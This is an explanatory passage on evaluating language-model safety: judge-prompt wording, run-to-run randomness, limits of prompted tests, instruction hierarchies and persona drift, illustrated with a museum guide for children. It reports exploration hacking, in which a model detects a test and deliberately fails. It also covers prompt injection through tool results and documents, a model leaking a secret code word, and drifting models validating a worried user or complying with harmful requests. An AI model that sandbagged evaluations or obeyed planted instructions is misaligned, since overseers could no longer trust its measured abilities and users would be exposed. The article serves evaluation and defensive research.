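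Other results varied less between prompts. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. The order of models with similar rates was less stable. GLM-5 looked worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (26.6% against 19.4%) and better under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

Much of the change in the overall rate came from copyright requests. Their rate changed by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category changed by more than 5.4 points. Since copyright accounts for a quarter of the requests, it could shift the overall rate by about ten points on its own. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful, and the shared definition of harm doesn't settle it. The rate for chemical and biological requests changed by only 4.3 points, so separate rates for each category would be more informative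 than a single overall rate.

Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. It also used one main judge and ran each judge prompt only once on each answer. Some of the disagreement between prompts could therefore come from randomness in the judge's verdicts, though randomness alone would be unlikely to make one set of wordings consistently stricter.

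Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured that randomness directly. They gave 25 judges a total of 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. For example, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also ran each wording a second time without changing it. The effect of rewording is then

agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

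A negative result means that rewording a prompt changes more verdicts than repeating the same prompt does. The average was −18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, −5.7 when they answered yes or no about a fact, −4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and −3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers accounted for the similarity of models from the same company, only the effects for coherence and facts were clearly larger than the two-point difference they had chosen as meaningful.

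Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this subtraction can make a judge look less sensitive to wording simply because its ratings are inconsistent. Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of plain repeats and 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped by only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, because its ratings already varied so much on plain repeats. The researchers therefore excluded from their averages any case where a judge's repeated ratings matched less than 90% of the time.

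These results give some support to the teacher's choice of a yes-or-no criterion for frightening answers. The evidence is indirect, because the rating task used different texts as well as a longer scale, and it still showed the largest effect when the researchers reduced its ratings to two categories, perhaps because coherence is a vaguer idea than factual accuracy. No independent reader checked that the paired instructions asked for exactly the same judgement. Such a check can matter, because in an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less consistent than it was.

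Judges can also apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Haiku marked most answers in one category as unsafe under the standard that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more lenient. A designer has to decide which standard the product should meet and write it into the judge's prompt, because averaging the judges' verdicts can't settle a disagreement like that.

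### Asking the same thing again

An evaluation's results still vary randomly when the wording of its prompts stays the same. How much they vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, with no system prompt. A model judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses.

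Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as a refusal, an average of 11.4% of requests still received both refusal and compliance labels. If it counts as compliance, 17.8% did. Labels for copyright requests were again the least consistent. This suggests that chance, as well as the wording of the judge's prompt, affects how borderline cases are labeled.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation, but 5% to 12% of requests still changed label. Graphics chips can add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, which occasionally changes the most probable token and then the rest of the response. The judge also caused some of the changes. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 requests that changed label at temperature 0 did so even though all five responses were exactly the same.

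For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response agreed with the most common label from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single response was one of the five. The study covers only small models, so it can't show how often a current commercial model changes its answer.

A single run can still give a reasonable overall rate. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated whole tests in which the software always picked the most probable token. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed from run to run, but these changes nearly cancelled out because, unlike those caused by a stricter judge prompt, they went in both directions. The main measure of harm moved by 1 to 6 percentage points.

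Whether to repeat questions or add new ones depends on what the designer wants to know. If m is the number of different questions, n the number of runs of each, and p a question's chance of a bad answer, the uncertainty in the overall rate is

standard error = √{[variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / n] / m}

Suppose one question in ten gets a frightening answer half the time and the rest never do, so the true rate is 5%. Asking two hundred questions once each estimates that rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Asking each of them five times reduces the error only to 1.2 points, while asking a thousand different questions once each reduces it to 0.7. A thousand answers therefore give a more precise estimate of the overall rate when each comes from a different question.

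Repeated runs are better for finding which questions can go wrong. A single run of the two hundred questions would expose only about ten of the twenty faulty ones, while five runs would expose about nineteen. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a given prompt fails stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples, which is more than most teams could run for every question. A designer could run every question a few times and take the larger number of samples only where a single failure would be serious, such as when the lost child asks for help.

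The right number also depends on how often a user can try. A boy who wants the guide to swear needs it to happen only once. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that write code, accounts for this by reporting the share of tasks in which an attack succeeds at least once in n runs. If an attack worked in k of four recorded runs, the chance that a random selection of n of them includes a success is

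1 − C(4 − k, n) / C(4, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from a, and is zero if n is larger than a. An attack that worked once in four runs has a 25% chance of appearing in one run and a 50% chance of appearing in two. If it failed in all four, the formula gives zero, but the real chance may be higher.

### What a prompted test cannot rule out

A test with prompts shows what a model did with the text it received, but developers sometimes need to know what the model could do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. Trying to bring out such an ability is called elicitation. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the prompts may not have brought it out. Researchers can raise the highest known score with better prompts, but they can't prove that no one will find a higher one.

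Fine-tuning may reveal capabilities that prompting misses. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that prompts may fail to bring out a model's worst-case capabilities, particularly in open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can train them for a harmful purpose. A model that refuses a request under every prompt may have learned to refuse while keeping the knowledge needed to answer. A developer can test for this by training a copy of the model on the task with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If the ability still doesn't appear, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

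Even then the case isn't complete, because this training can reinforce only the successes that the model produces. A model that detected the test could avoid succeeding, which would leave the training with nothing to reward. The paper calls this exploration hacking. A weak result after training may also have a more ordinary cause, such as too little training or unsuitable data.

How much this matters depends on what people with access to the model can do with it. Children in a gallery can't fine-tune a museum's AI guide, so the main concern is how it behaves under the museum's own prompt. A company about to publish a model's weights has to consider what others could train the model to do, and a low score on a prompted test is weak evidence about that.

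The company also can't test every system prompt its customers will write. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the same requests were refused more or less often depending on the priority in the system prompt. A model that does well with no system prompt may do worse in a horror game, or in an office tool that tells it to be as helpful as possible. For the same reason, the museum can't rely on the developer's published safety scores.

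### What to put in the report

Readers need the full text of the system prompt and the judge's prompt, because a phrase such as "an expert safety judge" can describe wordings that produce very different rates. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends reporting the settings used to generate answers, the order of the questions, the number of prompt versions and the rule for combining their scores. Without that rule, a team could try five wordings and publish only the most favorable result. *The Wording Effect* (2026) avoids this by reporting each model's accuracy under the original wording and under the worst and best of the checked rewordings.

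A test of a shipped product should use the product's exact system prompt, which stays fixed until someone edits it, and the same model version, temperature, search software and filters. It should vary the users' messages and try reasonable rewordings of the judge's prompt.

For the museum guide, with invented figures, the result might read:

> The museum tested the guide as it runs in the gallery, with the model version, settings and full prompts listed below. It ran 200 questions typed by children five times each, keeping the children's spelling. The share of answers rated frightening was 4%, 5% or 9%, depending on which of three wordings was used for the judge's prompt. A teacher marked 100 of the answers, and her marks agreed most closely with the ratings from the wording that gave 5%. Under that wording, 23 questions had at least one answer rated frightening. The guide also declined to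 answer 3% of the harmless questions.

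## Which instruction does a model follow when instructions conflict?

The museum guide's system prompt limits every answer to three short sentences. If a child types "Tell me a really, really long story about the cat", no answer can fully satisfy both the designer and the child, even though the request is harmless. Developers train models to settle such conflicts by ranking instructions according to their source. Most models follow the ranking most of the time, but some open models rarely do.

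### The order of priority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. Instructions in the system prompt came first, then the user's, then any text returned by a tool such as a web search. OpenAI has since split the top level in two, with its own rules above those of whoever builds a product on the model. For the museum guide, the company that made the model ranks first, then the museum, then the child, and finally the curator's object list and other documents.

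An instruction from a lower level still counts if it is compatible with the higher ones. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a chatbot that sells cars should agree to speak Spanish but not to become a gardening helper. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule with sets. Going down the ranking, let B be the set of replies still allowed and C the set of replies that satisfy the next instruction. Then

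new B = B ∩ C, if at least one reply is in both sets

new B = B, if no reply is in both

The museum's rule limits B to replies of at most three short sentences. None of these is a really long story, so under the formula the model ignores the child's request. But the request could also count as two instructions, "tell me a story about the cat" and "make it long", and then the model ignores only the second. The guide might answer, "Long ago, a cat kept the mice away from her family's grain. When she died, they wrapped her up with great care. Can you find her pointed ears?" This is clearly better than ignoring the whole request, but the formula doesn't specify how to divide a request into instructions.

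Part of the original training taught the model to combine compatible instructions. Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. The trained model was much better at keeping its system prompt confidential and at resisting kinds of manipulation it hadn't been trained on. It also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

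The software around the model doesn't enforce this ranking. It adds markers that show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, but the markers enter the context window along with everything else. They affect the answer only because training taught the model to treat the marked text differently. Wallace and colleagues compare this with an operating system, which can stop a program from opening a file it has no permission to read. Nothing similar stops the guide from writing a fourth sentence. The designer's limit and the child's request only change how likely a longer answer is.

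### How often the higher instruction wins

The broadest recent test is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. The researchers ran each of its 2,323 conflicts five times on 32 model configurations. In some conflicts, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In others, the user's request is ordinary, but a document or tool result contains an instruction to do something else. Most of the forbidden behaviour, such as using a certain word, would be harmless in another setting, so the test measures how models rank instructions more than how cautious they are in general.

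On average across very different models, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when it conflicted with the user's request, and followed the user's request 69.6% of the time when it conflicted with a tool result. They succeeded more than 96% of the time in similar tasks without a conflict, so the conflict caused most of the failures.

| | Kept to the system prompt against the user | Kept to the user's request against a tool result |
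|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion weights | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The first three are commercial models from early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. The other three are open models, none of them small. Grok's scores show that a model can resist conflicting instructions from users and still follow those in a document. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such instructions on purpose, but the same weakness can lead a model to follow an innocent instruction in a file.

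Models followed some rules more reliably than others. They stayed within a permitted topic in 97.1% of conflicts with the user, which is encouraging for the rule that the guide should talk only about objects in the gallery. They obeyed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2% of these conflicts. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, they refused to close other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time but kept answering in the right language only 45.9% of the time. McCauley and colleagues suggest no single cause, but developers may well have trained models more heavily against damaging actions than against a change of language.

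The wording of the rule also mattered. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when users challenged it directly. A stricter version that also dictated the exact refusal scored 85.0%. Models then had to both keep the rule and give that refusal, so the lower score doesn't show that they broke the original rule more often.

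For tool results, a detailed warning in the system prompt raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both scored about 31% with no warning, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

These tests used text and a single request from the user. The results may not apply if the museum lets children send photographs. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found that models that follow a system prompt well in text don't necessarily do so when images are involved.

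### Separating the source from the position

A system prompt normally comes first in the context window, carries a special marker and reads like a set of rules. If a model follows it, any of these features could be the reason. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, isolated the effect of the system prompt in eight open models. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as using the past or the present tense. In one version of each test, one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In a control, both were in the user's message. The measure is

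effect of the system prompt = share of conflicts won by an instruction in the system prompt − share won by the same instruction when both are in the user's message

The eight models showed three patterns:

- In three models, placing an instruction in the system prompt helped it win. The effect was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, the largest of these, and about 20 for the other two.
- In three models, it made the instruction less likely to win, by 15 to 29 points. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.
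- In two models, it made almost no difference. For one of them, Gemma-3-27B, the standard chat format has no separate place for a system prompt and simply adds the text to the user's message.

All eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard.

The researchers then used Llama-3.1-8B's internal signals, taken just before it began its answer, to predict which instruction would win. A simple classifier was 97% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the two messages were 80% accurate, so the internal signals carry information beyond those surface features. The result shows that the outcome was largely settled before the answer began, but not that the model had worked out which instruction ought to win.

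By changing the signals with activation steering, the researchers raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts. In two of the eight arrangements they tried, steering had almost no effect. When they steered the signal that best predicted which instruction would win, the share reached only 15.6%. So far, the evidence covers only how one small model settles conflicts over format and style, and it doesn't offer a fix that a museum could use.

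Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the possible causes further by keeping each instruction's text fixed and varying its position, its marker (system, user or tool) and a written label such as "Operator policy". They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion weights. Most of the percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

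Order had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the same instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Order matters even if users never challenge the designer's rules. If her system prompt first asks for short answers and later asks for full explanations, the model will probably give short answers.

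The marker mattered too, but its effect depended on the model's training. When a policy at the start of the system prompt conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model usually did not follow the policy. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed it in 63% and 76% of the replies that took an action, and in 35% and 51% of all replies.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system prompt than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The researchers can't tell whether the marker caused it, because the chat software also puts its tool descriptions in the system prompt, next to the policy. The drop didn't appear in tasks that only asked for a certain format, so it may not affect a guide that only answers questions.

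### Missing a rule, misranking it or failing to act on it

An answer alone doesn't show why a model broke a rule, but some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses this reasoning to separate three kinds of failure. Suppose the guide tells the child a twelve-sentence story despite the limit of three. Its reasoning might never mention the limit. It might mention both the limit and the child's request, but conclude that the request comes first. Or the guide might correctly conclude that it must stop at three sentences and still write twelve.

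Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program checked each answer, and a model judge read the reasoning behind the failures. When the conflicting instructions were close together, Qwen failed mostly by ranking them wrongly. As the conversation between them grew longer, it missed the earlier instruction more often. In tests involving confidential information, Claude's failures were mostly of the third kind.

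In one of those tests, a model wrote in its reasoning that it mustn't reveal a code word, then included the word when it described its instructions to the user. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not accurately reflect what the network computed.

This distinction changes how to read an apparently alarming result in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026). Models received two tasks, each with the other as its input. In a simplified version, the system prompt asks for the user's message in capital letters, and the user's message asks for the system prompt backwards. The correct answer is the user's message in capitals. Across six open models, the share of exactly correct answers ranged from 9.7% for Qwen3.6-27B to 55.0% for Nemotron3.5-Lightning.

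Chen and colleagues examined the replies that matched neither task's correct answer. In 97.5% of Qwen's, the model had named the right task but carried it out incorrectly. This kind of failure was also the most common in seven of the other eight models they examined. Some tasks were fiddly, such as sorting every character by its numerical code, and one wrong character counted as a failure. The low scores therefore reflect difficulty with precise text processing as much as disobedience, so Qwen's percentages don't mean that it sided with the user nine times out of ten.

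### How far training and checking help

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini, a small commercial model, on conflicts with simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering only in capitals and lower-case letters. A second model kept writing new messages to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and a program checked the result. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

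Averaged over 16 tests, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training. When people searched for weaknesses, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. For conflicts between a deployer and a user, like the one over the length of the story, it rose from 83% to 95%, but for conflicts between the top-level rules and the deployer's, it stayed at 86%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and it also scored lower on a measure of users' preferences.

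Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on 9,544 of their paired tasks. Unusual as these tasks are, the training improved results on four benchmarks with more realistic conflicts. The measure was

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

After training, scores on tasks with conflicting instructions rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. A few scores exceeded 100%, which means a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of overtraining on conflicts and recommend mixing in ordinary requests. They didn't test the trained models against people or software searching for new weaknesses.

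A model can also check itself without further training. Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma almost always identified a conflict when asked directly, even in conversations where it went on to break the rule. They tested one check that looks for conflicts while the model answers, and another that reviews the finished answer and rewrites it if necessary. In long conversations with rules about format and wording, the second check reduced failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

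The checks worked less well against attacks that adapted to the model's replies. On GPT-5.3, the first check reduced successful attacks by 45% and the second by 30%. Reviewing the answer also made the typical wait noticeably longer, by 48% in a test with Gemma. With Claude, both checks raised needless warnings on more than one in ten ordinary requests about format and wording.

### Writing at only one level

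The museum's designer can't retrain the model, and in a custom chatbot she usually can't add a check or choose where the software puts her text. Her best option is often to remove the conflict. She could write, "Answer in no more than three short sentences, or up to eight if a child asks for a story." A child's request for a story then fits the rule, so the model doesn't have to choose between them. The exception belongs next to the limit, because if it appears later and seems to contradict the limit, the model may follow the limit instead.

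For a rule that must have no exceptions, such as never asking for a child's address, she can add that it applies whatever the child says. Marking some rules as more important may help a little. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, most of the Qwen models followed numbered priorities better when they reasoned before answering. But none of the 14 models tested followed the correct order of even two priority levels in at least 95% of usable replies.

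Some conflicts are hidden from her. The company that made the model may have its own rules about discussing death with children, and these outrank her instruction to be honest about it. If the guide still gives evasive answers after she has rewritten the instruction several times, the cause may be a rule or training that she can't change.

Children are even less likely to find out what happened. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that pointed out a conflict or hedged about it, and found them in at most 2.9% of cases for any model. A child who gets three sentences may conclude that the guide doesn't know any long stories. The designer can prevent this by telling the guide to explain the limit, for example by saying "I only tell tiny stories here."

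The curator's instructions carry the least authority because she writes only in the object list. If she adds "Remind children not to lean on the glass" to an entry, a well-trained model may treat it as information about the object and never remind anyone. She should ask the designer to move the line to the system prompt. The designer could instead tell the guide to follow any notes in the list marked "for the guide". McCauley and colleagues consider this kind of delegation legitimate because the authority comes from the system prompt. But anyone who can edit the list could then give the guide instructions with the museum's authority.

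## How long does behaviour set by a prompt last?

The museum guide's system prompt stays in the context window, word for word, throughout a child's conversation, but its effect may fade before the conversation ends. After forty questions, about a hundred tokens of instructions are followed by several thousand tokens of conversation, about half of it written by the model. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a gradual departure from a set character or manner. Its speed and direction depend on the model and the topic of conversation.

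### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one copy might have instructions to reply in French and the other to express joy in every reply. To test whether the French instruction still worked at the fifth round, they went back to that point and replaced the partner's message with a standard question about visiting London. A program then measured how French the answer was. They wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the results over 200 conversations.

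Over eight rounds of conversation, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, gradually stopped following its prompt. It also began to follow its conversation partner's prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's replies. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

The researchers suspected the attention heads. At each step, a head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. If it divided attention evenly, the share left for the system prompt would be

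share = tokens in the system prompt / tokens in the window

so a prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. In a head that the researchers tracked in a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. So length alone doesn't explain the decline. Li and colleagues offer falling attention as a hypothesis, since the two things happening together doesn't show that one causes the other.

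The model's own replies may add to the drift, because they work as demonstrations. A few answers of four sentences make another one likelier.

Some of the drift in the two-chatbot experiment could also come from the chatbot's partner rather than the length of the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates and found that each model, paired with a copy of itself, settled into a characteristic style whatever the topic. When different models were paired, they shifted towards each other's styles, though unequally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

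### A character that fades and a default that moves

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by fixing the user's lines in advance. They told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others made ordinary requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model test questions at each one.

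As the conversations went on, the models kept to their characters less well in knowledge, style and consistency, and the decline was greater when the user asked for practical help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those they gave with no persona. The conversations always fit within the context window, so the instruction was still there. But they were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so most users will see only the early part of the decline.

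Fading had some benefits. At first, models playing a character were more willing to answer harmful requests than the same models without one, and the difference shrank as the character faded. In the interviews, however, these models also refused more harmless requests over time. The museum guide would most likely drift towards the sensible adult answer that the model gave without a prompt.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that a model's default character can move too. The three open models they studied had 27 to 70 billion weights and were given no system prompt. They subtracted the average internal signals for hundreds of other characters from those for the default, which gave them an axis with the helpful assistant at one end. They then tracked each model's position on this axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user.

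The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or whether the AI was conscious. In one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B told a user whose beliefs worried their family, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked whether a model keeps a character that a prompt gave it, while Lu and colleagues asked whether a model without such a prompt keeps the character it got from training. Both results make sense if the recent conversation pulls a model towards the kind of speaker who would normally take part in it. An assistant would normally answer a request for a recipe, so such requests gradually weaken a prompted vampire character but leave an unprompted assistant unchanged. People usually make painful confessions to a confidant, so a confession shifts the unprompted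 assistant towards that role.

Lu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but predicted the change since the previous reply poorly (0.10). In a case study, they told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Questions about its background moved it further from the assistant, while practical questions about investing brought it back. It had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

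Recent content can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted characters also faded in interviews about themselves, though more slowly. The measures also differ, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored what the models wrote, whereas position along the axis is measured inside the model.

### Long working sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, is the widest comparison of current models. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions in which an agent had helped them, mostly to write software. The comparison of 23 models used one of these sessions, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

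At 12 points they made a copy of the conversation so far, asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, and threw the copy away. The question therefore couldn't affect anything later. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model judge scored from 0 to 3 how far each answer kept to the cautious manner of a trained assistant, and

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

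When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for its favourite programming language after filler, it said that it didn't have personal preferences. After part of the real session, it answered "Python" and gave its reasons. Some users would prefer the second answer, so the gap measures change, not harm. The gap also concerns the manner that models acquire in training, because no one had prompted these models to play a character.

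The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1, so neither the maker nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted it. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost no gap.

Sonnet 4.5 drifted after a single step and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth, so the drift was not a gradual decline. Across all 57 sessions, measured with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real history, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context window rather than the amount.

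This may be why compaction didn't help. When a session outgrows the context window, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, but what remains is still a record of people and an agent at work. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, too little to matter by the standard the researchers had set beforehand.

Two things weaken these figures. Five judges from different model families disagreed about whether Sonnet 5 had drifted, with average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17, though they agreed on which models drifted more than others. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a transcript that Claude had written, so the gap may partly reflect how readily a model takes on another model's manner.

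The real session also made some models less likely to follow a simple format rule. When asked for one computer command with nothing before it, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the real session than after filler. Opus 4.1 was among them, although its manner had hardly changed. A designer who finds that her guide still sounds right after an hour can't assume that it still keeps to three sentences. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats.

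### Reminders and their effects

The obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared ways of repeating it in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four model judges rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

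With no reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student had lost most of the symptoms. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later part of the decline by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed it by 22% to 27%. An instruction that another model wrote after checking which behaviours had faded worked best, slowing the decline by 87%. Even then, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9, partly because scores dropped in all the conversations before the first reminder.

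The 87% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the ratings for each symptom on the same scale that the researchers used to measure success. It could therefore correct the student on exactly the points being measured. The result still supports telling the student what has gone wrong rather than repeating everything. Waiting for drift before repeating the persona or the short reminder was no better overall than repeating them on a fixed schedule.

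In this study, each reminder disappeared from the context window after one reply. Scores held roughly steady over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over those without one. A reminder typed into a normal chat stays in the context window, so its effect may last longer.

Ding and colleagues tested a remedy that lasted. Their anchor is an exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted once. One user message reminds the model that it is an AI without preferences, another gives an example of the wanted format, and a scripted reply follows each. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the average score for manner from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.5, its effect hadn't weakened after 20 further turns.

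A similar exchange about converting units, with nothing about the model's character, reached 2.00, so any tidy interruption produces part of the effect. Stating the anchor's instructions both before the session and just before the question reached 2.99. The anchor also nearly supplies the test's answers, since it includes a denial of having preferences and the test asks about preferences. On four strict formats that the anchor didn't demonstrate, it did no better than the exchange about units.

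| Remedy | Measured effect | Use in an ordinary chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole persona | Decline 35–38% slower | Paste it in again |
| Short reminder to follow it | Decline 22–27% slower | Type it |
| Name the behaviour that has slipped | Decline 87% slower | Type it, after noticing the slip without a monitor's help |
| Anchor of about 78 tokens | Manner score up from 1.54 to 2.91 | Type the two messages; the model writes its own replies |
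| Instruction at the start and again before the question | Manner score 2.99 | Type it twice |
| Hold the internal signals near the assistant end | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that impose a bad persona | Not available |

The last row describes activation capping, a method from Lu and colleagues. It corrects the signals only when they fall below a set threshold on the axis, and it requires access to the model's internals.

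All the typed remedies depend on the person in the conversation knowing what the behaviour should be. The exhibition designer knows, but she isn't there, and no child will remind the guide to use short words. She normally can't use a custom chatbot's settings page to insert a message at the twentieth turn, though an engineer could add that feature to the museum's own software.

She can describe the manner she wants in specific terms in the system prompt. Ding and colleagues tested this by putting the anchor's text in the system prompts of four Claude models. The models scored 2.50 to 2.85, slightly below the 2.77 to 3.00 they scored with the inserted exchange but far above the 0.83 to 1.67 they scored after the session alone. This may not be enough for an elaborate character, since the vampire and the others faded even though the system prompt described them. The museum can also have its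 tablets start a new conversation for each child, which removes the accumulated text.

### Ten rules at 95% each

A prompt can also fail in the first reply, simply because it asks for too much. Suppose the guide's prompt has grown to ten instructions and the model follows each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of replies that follow all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four replies in ten break at least one rule, although every rule looks reliable when tested alone. Independence is an assumption. If the failures always occurred together in the same replies, 95% of replies would be perfect. If no two ever occurred together, only 50% would be. Real rules probably fall somewhere between, because a reply that runs too long is also more likely to contain a hard word.

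| Number of rules | All followed, if each holds 95% of the time | All followed, if each holds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

The table keeps the reliability of each rule fixed, but adding rules can also make each one less reliable. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules were ones a program could check, such as including a word, avoiding a word or ending with an exact line. With 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all.

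A count of zero is compatible with a model that follows most of its rules. Each model wrote 160 replies at that length, and a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would be expected to get only two or three of them entirely right. Eliav also cites a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that tested 20 models with up to 500 rules. The strongest models held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply.

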